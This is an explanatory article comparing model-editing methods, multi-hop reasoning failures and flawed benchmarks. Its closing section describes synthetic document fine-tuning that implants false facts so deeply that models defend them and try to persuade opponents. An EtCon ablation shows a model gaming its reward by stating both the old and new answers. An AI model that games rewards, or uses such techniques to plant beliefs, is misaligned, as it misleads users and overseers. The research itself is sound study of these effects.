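With chain-of-thought prompting, IFMET scored 31.0% on all 3,000 cases, compared with 17.0% for PMET and 42.8% for the unedited model on the original facts. It therefore closed a little over half of the gap between PMET and the unedited model. In the cases with late edits, it raised accuracy from 6.5% to 33.4% when the model answered without writing out its steps.

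However, the researchers built the two-hop sentences from MQuAKE's own facts, so some may closely resemble the test questions. A developer who edits a real model doesn't know which questions users will ask, and thousands of them can depend on a fact about Spain without naming it.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tried a simpler approach that it calls Redundant Editing, which uses ROME to write the same fact into several layers of GPT-J at once. The model was told to answer without writing out steps. "Neighbours" is CounterFact's score for preserving facts about similar subjects, measured on 100 edits. Fluency falls as the generated text becomes more repetitive.

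| Layers edited | First-hop edits | Second-hop edits | Average | Neighbours | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% | 621 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% | 543 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 50.8% | 462 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% | 290 |

The single edits fit the timing explanation. An edit in layer 5 worked better for the first hop, and an edit in layer 20 worked better for the second. But the layer 20 edit was still poor at the second hop, partly because it often failed even when the direct question was reworded. The subject's key changes more with the wording in later layers. The similarity (1 means the same direction) between the keys for two wordings of the same prompt fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

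With six copies, average accuracy rose by 15.5 percentage points, or 96%. All of the gain came from second-hop edits, while accuracy on first-hop edits fell by 5 points. The model still got more than two thirds of the questions wrong on average, and the edits damaged its other outputs. It rated the true answer more likely than the edited one for only 17% of similar subjects, and its fluency score fell by more than half.

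This damage also makes the gain harder to interpret, because the new object is the right answer to the multi-hop question when the edit is in the second hop. Suppose an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain and the edited model now places most buildings in Spain. If asked which country the tallest building in the world is in, it will answer "Spain" without identifying the building. So some of the 39.8% may be a side effect of the damage, although the experiment can't show how much.

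### When the new object crowds out the right answer

Timing doesn't explain why models also fail when the question names the edited subject. In MQuAKE's 1,824 cases with early edits, PMET cut the share of old answers from 38.4% to 23.6%, but the edited model gave the correct new answer in only 12.1% of cases.

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) argues that overfitting causes this failure. Editing methods adjust the weights until one short prompt produces the new object, so the model may learn to give that object whenever the subject appears. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model may answer "Steve Jobs" to "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?"

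They built a test called EVOKE to measure this. As well as multi-hop questions, it asks for other facts about the edited subject, such as when Microsoft was founded, and for the same fact about other subjects, such as who founded Amazon. The new object is the wrong answer to all of these, so its probability should stay close to zero. The table gives average probabilities for GPT-J, including a version of ROME called LTI that Zhang, Ye and colleagues designed to reduce overfitting:

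| GPT-J | New object, multi-hop question | Right answer, multi-hop question | New object, other facts about the subject | New object, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.3% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| MEMIT | 25.8% | 18.5% | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| ROME | 41.0% | 18.0% | 54.2% | 2.5% |
| ROME with LTI | 11.1% | 17.2% | 10.2% | 0.7% |

After a ROME edit, the new object was on average more than twice as probable as the right answer to a multi-hop question. The right answer was more probable in only 34.9% of cases. The last two columns show that the edit was tied to the subject rather than to the kind of fact, as expected from the ROME formula.

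Editing with ROME also raised the probability of the right answer, from 5.2% to 18.0%, but it raised the probability of the new object far more.

When Zhang, Ye and colleagues added paraphrases of the new fact to MEMIT's edits, the edited model did worse on every task except recognising paraphrases, probably because it had learned the link between subject and object even more firmly. Adding other true facts about the subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, helped.

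LTI reduces overfitting by making the edited model's internal state resemble that of an unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. It cut the probability of the new object from 41.0% to 11.1% and doubled the share of questions on which the right answer was more probable than the new object. But it also slightly lowered the probability of the right answer, from 18.0% to 17.2%, and did the same with MEMIT and on the smaller GPT-2 XL. Overfitting can make the new object more probable than a right answer the model has nearly reached, but reducing overfitting doesn't make the model any better at finding the next fact.

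EVOKE's probabilities don't translate directly into a share of correct answers, and its edits all insert false facts. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses EVOKE, with its 1,489 edits, partly because its multi-hop items are complete questions, whereas some other tests use long unfinished sentences that steer the model towards the answer.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

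The two explanations predict different wrong answers. The model should give the old answer if the edit comes too late, and the new object if the edit is too strong. Overfitting of this kind can't cause a failure on a second-hop edit, because the new object is then the correct answer. The results so far match both predictions. Models mostly kept the old answer when the edit came late in the chain, and the new object became far too probable when the question named the edited subject.

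They also predict that different remedies will work. Deeper copies of an edit should help only when the second hop needs it, which is what Redundant Editing found. Ruling out the new object as an answer should help when the first hop needs the edit. The same paper tried this by removing the new object from GPT-J's possible answers. After a single edit in layer 5, the number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121, while the unedited model went from 121 to 125. Overfitting could therefore account for almost all of the drop on those questions. With six copies, the number rose only from 23 to 52, so the extra copies must have done other damage too. (The counts don't match the accuracies in the earlier table, so the paper evidently scored the two experiments differently.)

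The RippleEdits results fit less well. On recent and random facts, GPT-J edited with ROME did better on second-hop questions than on first-hop ones. The test's generous scoring may partly explain this, because a model that overproduces the new object would gain on second-hop edits but not on first-hop ones. For popular subjects the order was reversed, so the position of the edit can't be the only factor.

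A control question would help settle how much deeper edits achieve. After changing Spain's capital to Hartford in several layers, a researcher could ask for the capital of the country where Lyon is. A model that has used the edit properly would answer "Paris", while "Hartford" would suggest that it gives the new object too freely. The researcher could also put "Pablo Picasso was a citizen of Spain" before the question about his country's capital. If timing is the main obstacle, this should fix many second-hop failures, because the early layers would then process the word "Spain".

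### Why writing out the steps helps

Chain-of-thought prompting resembles that second test, except that the model writes the sentence itself. Each new word starts another pass through all the layers, so the model no longer has to fit both look-ups into one pass. Once the model has written "Spain" in the text, the early layers can produce its key and the edit can supply Hartford.

Writing out the steps should also help with overfitting. If the model writes "The founder of Microsoft is Steve Jobs", the new object appears in the edited fact, where it belongs. The next question is then about Jobs, whom the edit did not target, so the model can look up his college as usual. This may partly explain why ROME's overall score on MQuAKE more than doubled once GPT-J wrote out its steps.

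Written steps help only a little when edits come late in the chain. With PMET, they raised accuracy on those cases from 6.5% to 11.9%, and the model still gave the old answer in 43.2% of them. These scores don't show whether GPT-J failed to write down the bridge entity or wrote it down and then recalled the old fact. The first seems more likely, since edited models nearly always give the new fact when a question names its subject.

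## Have newer weight-editing methods solved the problem?

Methods published since 2025 damage a model less and make it state new facts more reliably, but edited models still answer most multi-hop questions wrongly. After 1,000 edits with EtCon, one of the strongest methods, a model correctly answered 24% of two-hop MQuAKE questions, compared with 69% before any edit. Critics also found in 2025 that edited models answer even direct questions about the new fact less well than the usual tests had indicated.

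### AlphaEdit: steering edits away from stored knowledge

ROME and MEMIT keep the average disturbance to other keys small. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, allows only changes that leave the values of a chosen set of keys unchanged.

K₀ holds those keys, which usually come from a background text such as Wikipedia. If Δ is the change to the weight matrix, their values stay the same when ΔK₀ = 0. The directions that K₀ leaves free are called its null space, and AlphaEdit projects every update into it. Among the updates that remain, it picks the one that minimises

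‖ΔK − R‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + ‖Δ‖²

As in MEMIT's formula, K holds the new facts' keys and R holds the gaps to their target values. K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, so the middle term protects those edits from later ones. The last term keeps the change small.

The earlier example with two-entry keys, in which ROME edited (1,0), shows the effect. If K₀ contains the similar key (0.6,0.8), the edit can use only the direction at right angles to it, (0.8,−0.6). An update in that direction that still reaches the target exactly gives these shares:

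| Key | Share of the edit with ROME | Share when (0.6,0.8) is protected |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the edited subject | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6,0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | −0.75 |

The protected key no longer moves, but the key (0,1), which did not move under ROME, now moves three quarters as far as the edited one, in the opposite direction. Protecting (0,1) too would make the edit impossible. Real keys have thousands of entries, so there is far more room for edits, but the guarantee covers only the knowledge that K₀ represents.

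It also can't protect other facts about the edited subject. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, derived a limit that explains why. Let d be the similarity between the edited key k and a key whose value must not change, where 0 means at right angles and 1 means the same direction. The edit can use only the part of k at right angles to the protected key, so the value for k can move by at most B‖k‖√(1 − d²), where B is the maximum size of the update. At d = 0.9, this limit is 44% of what it is at d = 0. Two sentences that open with the same subject share a key, so d = 1 and the value can't move at all.

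Their measurements on GPT-J fit this. For each edit, they listed facts about the same subject that should not change, such as the capital and currency of the United States after an edit to its president. A single AlphaEdit edit turned 71.2% of these facts from right to wrong, compared with 65.9% for both ROME and MEMIT. AlphaEdit did slightly better on facts that should change, getting 66.8% of them right, against 60.5% for ROME and 58.2% for MEMIT.

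AlphaEdit's projection doesn't help a model reason with the new fact either. It adds a constraint to updates like MEMIT's, so a model that reaches the edited subject too late in the network should still miss the edit. IFMET and Redundant Editing address that problem more directly by also writing the fact into deeper layers.

### How the usual tests flattered edited models

Papers on editing usually report that edited models recall nearly every new fact. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked this on ordinary questions in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. Their test, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", drawn from three widely used question-answering datasets. They edited models to correct their wrong answers, one at a time, and asked the questions again.

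Across six editing methods, the edited versions of Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat answered an average of 38.5% of these questions correctly. The paper contrasts this with 96.8%, which matches the average for the same methods and questions under the older test conditions. The change in test conditions therefore explains the gap better than the difficulty of the questions does.

The average covers very different methods. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, reached 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and MEND 33.3%. The average would be 52.0% without WISE (21.6%) and GRACE (1.2%), which store edits in added modules and leave the original weights unchanged.

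Yang and colleagues then changed the conditions separately on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 of the questions. The older tests had four advantages:

- The test used the same bare question as the edit, with no instructions around it.
- Under a procedure called teacher forcing, the program gave the model the correct answer's tokens as it went along. A model that got "Horacio" wrong would still see "Horacio" before it had to produce "Coppola".
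- The score was the share of matching tokens, so a partly correct answer earned credit.
- The program cut off the output at the length of the correct answer.

Each successive column of the table shows their results with one more advantage removed. In the last two columns, another language model grades each answer as right or wrong.

| Method | Old conditions | With instructions | Model sees only its own tokens | Right-or-wrong grading | Model decides when to stop |
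|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| WISE | 90.8% | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

In the abstract of the published version, Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe flaw because it reveals both the content and the length of the correct answer. Their own figures suggest that the length matters more. Scores for the four methods other than GRACE fell by 17 to 37 points when the model had to decide when to stop, and by 8 to 25 points when the correct tokens were withheld.

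When edited models have to end their own answers, they often continue too long. One answered a question about when April Fools' Day ends with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", when the expected answer was "April 1st". Another kept repeating the name of Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize. Some low scores therefore reflect models that have learned the new answer but add faulty text after it. The added text is still a problem for users, who see the whole reply.

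These experiments tested only direct and reworded questions. They show that a method can fail when no multi-hop reasoning is needed, which matters when interpreting multi-hop scores from newer papers.

### What a thousand successive edits do

Facts keep changing, so a developer would have to edit the same model repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another, recall averaged 12.4% on Llama-2-7b-chat, 8.9% on Mistral-7b and 6.5% on Llama-3-8b. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on all three models.

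Even the exceptions had drawbacks. FT-M did best, with 53.1% on Llama-2-7b-chat, but the edited model answered only 7.2% of the unrelated questions as it should. GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged, but the edited model recalled only about 2% of the new facts.

Editing in batches didn't solve the problem. MEMIT worked best with all 1,000 edits in one batch and FT-M with one edit at a time, but no setting tested on Llama-3-8b reached 30%. A smaller run used MEMIT to edit 100 facts in five groups of 20. The model lost facts from the first group as later groups were added, and it learned each new group less well than the one before.

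AlphaEdit's middle term is meant to prevent this kind of forgetting. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaEdit under similar conditions, with 1,000 successive edits and free-form answers. The table gives their QAEdit results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Unrelated" is the share of unrelated questions answered correctly.

| Method | Llama: new fact | Llama: reworded | Llama: unrelated | Qwen: new fact | Qwen: reworded | Qwen: unrelated |
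|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12.7% | 12.5% | 44.3% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 36.2% |
| FT-M | 34.1% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 30.7% |
| MEMIT | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.2% | 14.9% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EtCon | 70.7% | 62.7% | 33.6% | 75.1% | 63.0% | 32.3% |

AlphaEdit held up better than MEMIT on Llama but severely damaged the Qwen model. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam with four options per question, Qwen's score fell from 79.5% to 23.0%, about what guessing would give. AlphaEdit's best result was on Llama, where the edited model recalled 61.0% of CounterFact's false facts.

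Li and colleagues tested AlphaEdit as a rival to their own method, using default settings from a shared toolkit, so a team that tuned it to each model might do better. Huang and colleagues got a far higher figure for AlphaEdit, 97.8%, after 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to LLaMA3. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, whereas Li and colleagues judged the text the model wrote. Huang and colleagues also gave every method facts related to each edit.

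### EtCon: practising the new fact

Li and colleagues argue that a model can store a new fact without using it when it writes freely, because editing trains it on correct text, whereas it must later continue from text it wrote itself. EtCon (Edit then Consolidate) therefore works in two stages.

The editing stage is a restrained form of fine-tuning. The original model writes out reasoning towards the new answer, the program adds the verified answer at the end, and training then changes feed-forward weights in five early layers. Training stops raising a token's probability once it passes 1.6 times its value before the edit, so a token that began at 10% gets no further push after 16%. This limits how much any single edit can distort the model.

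The consolidation stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The model writes eight answers to each question, and the program scores them. Accuracy counts for 70% of the score, and the rest depends on format, omitting extra material, and reasoning that agrees with the answer. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If accuracy were the only criterion and three of the eight answers were right, the average would be 0.375, so each right answer would get +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375.

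If all eight answers were wrong, their accuracy scores would be equal and training would have nothing to reinforce, which is probably why the model needs an edit first. On ZsRE, an older question-answering test, consolidation raised the score of an unedited Llama-3 from 2.8% to 5.2%, but it raised the score of one already edited with FT-M from 16.6% to 62.9%.

Most of the gain comes from this practice. On CounterFact, the editing stage alone left recall at 3.3%, and consolidation raised it to 67.1%. EtCon also kept working over longer runs, although recall on ZsRE fell from 73.5% after 1,000 edits to 58.2% after 3,000. In the QAEdit test, the Llama model answered about a quarter fewer unrelated questions correctly after EtCon's edits, and Qwen about a tenth fewer.

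Training with rewards caused its own failures when Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward. In one case, the edit changed the citizenship of Fernando Santos, a Portuguese football coach, to the United States. Without the reward for consistency, the model reasoned that Santos was Portuguese, answered "the United States", then added a correction saying he was Portuguese. Without the reward for leaving out extra material, it gave both countries. The model evidently still had the old fact and had learned to mention the new one to earn the reward.

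### How far EtCon improves reasoning

Li and colleagues also ran 1,000 single-edit cases from the corrected version of MQuAKE, asking models to reason step by step. They don't name the model they used for this test. After editing with EtCon, the model gave the new fact when asked directly in 54.1% of cases, and it answered 24.2% of two-hop, 14.6% of three-hop and 33.3% of four-hop questions correctly. Graded against the original answers, the unedited model had scored 69.1%, 36.2% and 85.4% on the multi-hop questions.

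By a rough estimate, if the model used every edit it could recall and otherwise reasoned as well as before, it would answer about 54.1% × 69.1% = 37% of the two-hop questions, 20% of the three-hop ones and 46% of the four-hop ones. Its actual scores were between 65% and 75% of those figures. So recall failures account for much of EtCon's shortfall, whereas Zhong and colleagues' models recalled nearly every edit and still failed on multi-hop questions. The estimate assumes that recall and reasoning fail independently, and guessable answers in long chains could inflate the result.

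EtCon acknowledges that its method makes limited progress on reasoning because the training includes only single-fact questions. It suggests adding multi-hop questions to the reward. That might help, but a developer would have to know in advance which kinds of consequences of an edit matter.

They also tried editing deeper layers, which should work better for second-hop facts if the timing explanation is right. On ZsRE, moving the edits from layers 7–11 to layers 17–21 raised direct recall slightly, from 73.5% to 76.7%, but lowered the score on unrelated questions from 30.2% to 17.3%. They didn't report multi-hop scores for the deeper edits.

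### JNO: editing the consequences too

Huang and colleagues' Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO) gives the editor one list of facts that should change along with the edit and another of facts that should stay the same. If an edit changes the US President from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, logical rules mined from Wikidata add that the First Lady changes from Jill Biden to Melania Trump. The capital and the currency go on the list of facts to preserve.

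JNO then chooses target values vᵢ for the edit and all the facts that should change with it, by minimising

Σ −log P(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first sum rewards values that produce the right new answers oᵢ*. The second discourages large changes, especially when the key kᵢ resembles that of a fact to preserve (dᵢ is the highest such similarity). The third discourages very different values for similar keys, since sᵢⱼ grows as two keys get closer. Such values are a problem because one matrix W + Δ has to produce them all, so vᵢ − vⱼ = (W + Δ)(kᵢ − kⱼ). If the keys are close and the values far apart, the matrix needs a large change, which would disturb other facts.

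If the planned values don't make the new answers probable enough, JNO refuses the edit. It refused 31 of 839 edits on LLaMA3, and these still count in its scores. Otherwise, it applies the plan with an AlphaEdit-style update. On the Popular group of RippleEdits, with ten edits at a time in succession, the LLaMA3 model with 8 billion weights scored as follows:

| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalisation | Two-hop questions | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity | Preservation |
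|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 95.2% | 58.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 43.2% | 62.6% | 55.7% | 41.4% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 73.3% | 72.4% | 63.8% |

JNO scored three points lower on the edited fact and at least ten points higher on everything else. Because every method received the same extra facts, JNO's advantage comes from planning them together. In a separate comparison with a MEMIT-style update, adding both lists without joint planning raised relation specificity only from 43.8% to 46.5%, while joint planning raised it to 69.2%.

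The scores aren't comparable with earlier ones on the same benchmark. Cohen and colleagues reported that MEMIT scored 7.0% for logical generalisation on GPT-J's Popular group, while Huang and colleagues reported 56.5%. For subject aliasing, Cohen's team reported 100% and Huang's 57.1%. The extra facts can't be the main reason for the differences, since MEMIT-style editing without them still scored 58.5% for logical generalisation on LLaMA3. The two teams must have scored or selected the questions differently.

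Better planning can't guarantee that an edit's consequences outside JNO's lists will be correct, because two edited models can agree on every fact in the lists and still disagree about a fact outside them. Adding a further layer of two-hop facts to the lists raised the two-hop score by only half a point and took about 66% longer.

### MQuAKE scores that can't be ranked

Huang and colleagues also tested 200 MQuAKE cases on LLaMA3, 80 with two hops and 60 each with three and four. They asked whether the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. As with CounterFact's scores, a pass doesn't mean that the model would write the new answer. Li and colleagues counted what the model actually wrote. Two methods appear in both tests:

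| Method | Li: 2 hops | Li: 3 hops | Li: 4 hops | Huang: 2 hops | Huang: 3 hops | Huang: 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 13.9% | 11.3% | 9.5% | 41.2% | 35.6% | 18.4% |
| EtCon | 24.2% | 14.6% | 33.3% | – | – | – |
| JNO | – | – | – | 46.4% | 40.7% | 24.5% |

JNO's figures look better than EtCon's on two and three hops, but they come from different tests and aren't directly comparable: MEMIT scored 35.9% on one and 1.1% on the other. JNO scored 46.4% on two-hop questions, so the edited model still favoured the old answer on more than half of them. The gap between JNO and AlphaEdit on those questions is about four cases out of 80, which could easily be chance.

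The test conditions also differ. Li and colleagues used single-edit cases and applied 1,000 edits in succession, while Huang and colleagues treated the other edits in each chain as related facts for the editor to coordinate. IFMET's scores come from GPT-J and other selections of MQuAKE. Ranking these methods by reasoning ability would require running them on the same cases, with the same model and scoring.

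### Does precise editing invite shortcuts?

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* makes a more basic objection. Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a tiny change to an input so that a network gives a chosen output. Such attacks often exploit patterns that mean nothing to a person. An editing method likewise looks for the smallest change to the weights that produces a chosen word, and its objective includes no cases where the model should withhold that word. They argue that seeking such a small change encourages shortcuts that ignore the rest of the sentence.

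They found that edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also tried the reverse edit, teaching models that her mother language is *not* English. The models still tended to answer "English", whether or not the test sentence contained "not". This is hard to explain if the edit had recorded the meaning of the sentence.

In a second test, they asked edited models whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. All nine methods did much worse on this than when the answer was the inserted word itself. Both tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All nine methods failed the negation test on all four datasets.

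The negation test is weaker evidence than it appears, because language models can mishandle "not" even without editing. Measuring the harm fairly would require comparing each edited model with its unedited version on sentences of the same form. The reversed edits and the true-or-false questions are better evidence, because those failures depend on what the model learned from the edit.

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), Xie and colleagues describe another weakness, which they call superficial editing. A model seems to have learned a new fact but goes back to the old one when given a carefully written prompt. Liu and colleagues cite the paper as a sign that editing breaks down in harder settings. This behavior fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit can outweigh the old fact without removing it. EtCon's model did something similar when it "corrected" its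 answer about Santos.

The claim that precise editing *necessarily* invites shortcuts is harder to defend. ROME's two-hop score on MQuAKE already counts against it, since GPT-J could use the new facts as written steps. JNO's results suggest that much of the problem comes from an objective that contains only the new fact. JNO still makes small, targeted changes to the weights, but the edited model overwrote fewer of the facts that should stay the same once Huang and colleagues added those facts and planned the values together.

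A second piece of evidence comes from EtCon, in which Li and colleagues varied how much of Qwen the editing stage could change. Recall on QAEdit was 47.3% when it could change all the weights and 75.1% when it changed only a few layers. If confining an edit to a small part of the network were the main problem, the broader change should have done better. But both versions had the same number of training steps, which may have been too few for the whole network, and the comparison measured recall, not reasoning. It therefore bears only indirectly on Zhong and colleagues' suggestion that local updates "hard code" a fact.

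Some editing researchers have responded to the criticism. Li and colleagues adopted the test conditions from *The Mirage of Model Editing* and designed EtCon to address the weakness it exposed. Huang and colleagues kept the older probability comparisons for CounterFact, and neither team reported results on negated sentences. Yang and colleagues themselves still consider changing a model's weights worth pursuing, and they did not test methods that put new facts in the prompt.

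## Can longer training change a belief more deeply than an edit?

Longer training can change a belief more deeply than an edit, mainly because the model can learn from thousands of varied documents that treat the new fact as true. In experiments from 2025, models trained this way used false facts in distantly related calculations and defended them in arguments, which models edited with AlphaEdit rarely did. This training struggled to instill facts that contradict basic science, and it may leave the old knowledge in the weights.

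Judging how deeply a belief has changed requires a standard for what should follow when one fact changes. MQuAKE and RippleEdits each use a list of correct answers, but a single edit may not determine those answers.

### What should follow from one changed fact?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that it often doesn't. Philosophers have debated belief revision, meaning how a rational person should respond to new information, for decades without settling on one theory. The paper lists 12 open problems for editing, several of which come from that debate.

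One difficulty is that a new fact can fit many possible worlds. If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Small changes raise the same difficulty. If we learn that the British Prime Minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, we still don't know where he lives. If an edit made the moon out of cheese, we wouldn't know whether the Apollo missions had brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

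The right conclusion also depends on what else the learner believes, so two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. So a tester would need to know a model's other beliefs before calling its answer irrational. Many consequences of a new fact are also only probable. Learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate changes the chance that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

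MQuAKE's WALL-E case shows how this affects a real test. Its edits make James Watt the film's creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the creator's employer should be in Beijing. But someone who learned that Watt had created a 2008 Pixar film would have to revise many other beliefs about him. Watt might have lived in our time and worked for Pixar, in which case the answer is still Emeryville, or the creator might be a different James Watt, whose employer is unknown.

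MQuAKE avoids these questions by changing only the edited facts. This convention is sensible because it gives each question one answer, but it isn't the only rational way to respond to the edit. A model that answers "Emeryville" may have ignored the edit or drawn a different conclusion from it, and the score can't distinguish the two.

The objection is much weaker for facts that really changed. When Sunak became Prime Minister, his wife became the Prime Minister's spouse, so a question about the spouse had a correct answer. GPT-J's near-total failure on MQuAKE's real changes after ROME and MEMIT edits is therefore still a valid result.

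### A test against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues also built a small artificial world in which the consequences of an edit can be worked out exactly. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from Wikidata facts and trained a transformer with 83 million weights on it from scratch. Some facts in this world make others more likely. For instance, where a person studied affects their probable occupation.

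Their standard is a Bayesian reasoner, which holds beliefs as probabilities and updates them by counting evidence. It computes the probability of an occupation as

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) × P(university | person)

where the sum runs over all universities. To estimate the probability of each university, the reasoner gives every option a starting count of 1 and adds 1 for each sentence that supports it.

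Suppose there are only two universities, A and B, and nine sentences in the corpus state that a person attended A. The probability of A is 10/11, or 91%. If an edit to B counts as 1,000 new sentences, the probability of B becomes 1,001/1,011, or 99%. Suppose also that 80% of A's graduates are film producers and 10% are politicians, while the figures for B are 10% and 70%. The probability that this person is a producer then falls from 74% to 11%, and the probability that they are a politician rises from 15% to 69%.

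Hase and colleagues edited their model with a light form of fine-tuning and compared its answers with the reasoner's on 5,000 test cases. The last two columns cover only the edits that should have changed the answer to a second question about the same subject:

| Share of answers that match the reasoner's | All edits: before | All edits: after | Second answer should change: before | Second answer should change: after |
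|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| A related fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |

The model learned every edit and left other subjects almost untouched, but it matched the reasoner on only 1% of the second facts that should have changed. In one case, the edit gave Grace Stone Coates a new university, which made "politician" her most likely occupation, but the model didn't update her occupation to match. It also didn't accept that the sentence stating she had attended the new university "is true".

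The 1% figure depends partly on the choice of ideal reasoner. The corpus also states people's occupations directly, but the formula uses Coates's occupation only as one case among many. A different reasoner, having read repeatedly that she was a producer, might reasonably keep that belief after learning that she had studied elsewhere. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that there are many ways to design the ideal reasoner. They also note that their model was too small to have learned basic logic, and its probabilities for logically related sentences were inconsistent even before the edits. The experiment therefore shows clearly that the edit didn't spread, but it is weaker evidence that the edit should have spread.

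They reason that editing trains a model to predict one continuation, and that nothing in ordinary training teaches it to work out the consequences of a changed fact. Some weights may give a coherent set of beliefs that includes the new fact, but there is no particular reason a few training steps on one sentence would find them.

### Training on documents from a world where the fact is true

Synthetic document fine-tuning addresses the underspecified edit by describing the new world in detail. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, start with a "universe context", a long description of a world in which the fact is true. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can say whether the length of a year changes too. Another language model then produces the training text:

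1. It draws the key facts from the description.
2. For each key fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks.
3. It plans specific documents of each type and writes them.
4. It criticises and revises each document.

The developer then trains the target model on the results as if they were ordinary web text. Wang and colleagues used 40,000 documents for most of their tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They say that a model believes a fact if it acts as though the fact were true in a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

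They trained models on false versions of events from before and after the end of the original training data, and on claims they called egregiously false, such as that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. Afterward, the models usually chose the false version in multiple-choice tests and gave it in open answers. In the hardest test, the model read descriptions of both the true and the false world and had to reason about which was real. Scores on this test fell steadily as the false claims became less plausible.

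In the gravity case, the result depended heavily on the question. After training on the inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it to solve a physics problem. But when given descriptions of the inverse cube and inverse square laws side by side, it identified the cube law as false. The old fact was evidently still available, like facts that resurface after weight edits.

### How deep did the new beliefs go?

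Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the same method more thoroughly and compared it with prompting and AlphaEdit. They gave 24 false facts, one at a time, to the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.3. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive instructions and kept the most effective one. They measured three aspects of belief depth.

To test whether models use a false fact in distant inferences, researchers trained a model to hold that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget task never mentions baking temperature, but hotter ovens wear out sooner. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually applied the false fact in such tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not, and often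 reflected one aspect of a fact but not a coherent whole. Training a model on the false gravity law even changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

To test whether the beliefs held up under challenge, the researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked models to find errors in a text that supported the false fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, but models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent.

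Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, do different amounts of reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce its belief in six false facts, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that current training doesn't teach models to question their own firm beliefs, though future training might.

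A model could act as if a statement were true while its internal vectors still represented it as false. To check for this, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to those vectors, to separate true statements from false ones. With both prompting and document training, the probe tended to classify the new fact as true and the old one as false.

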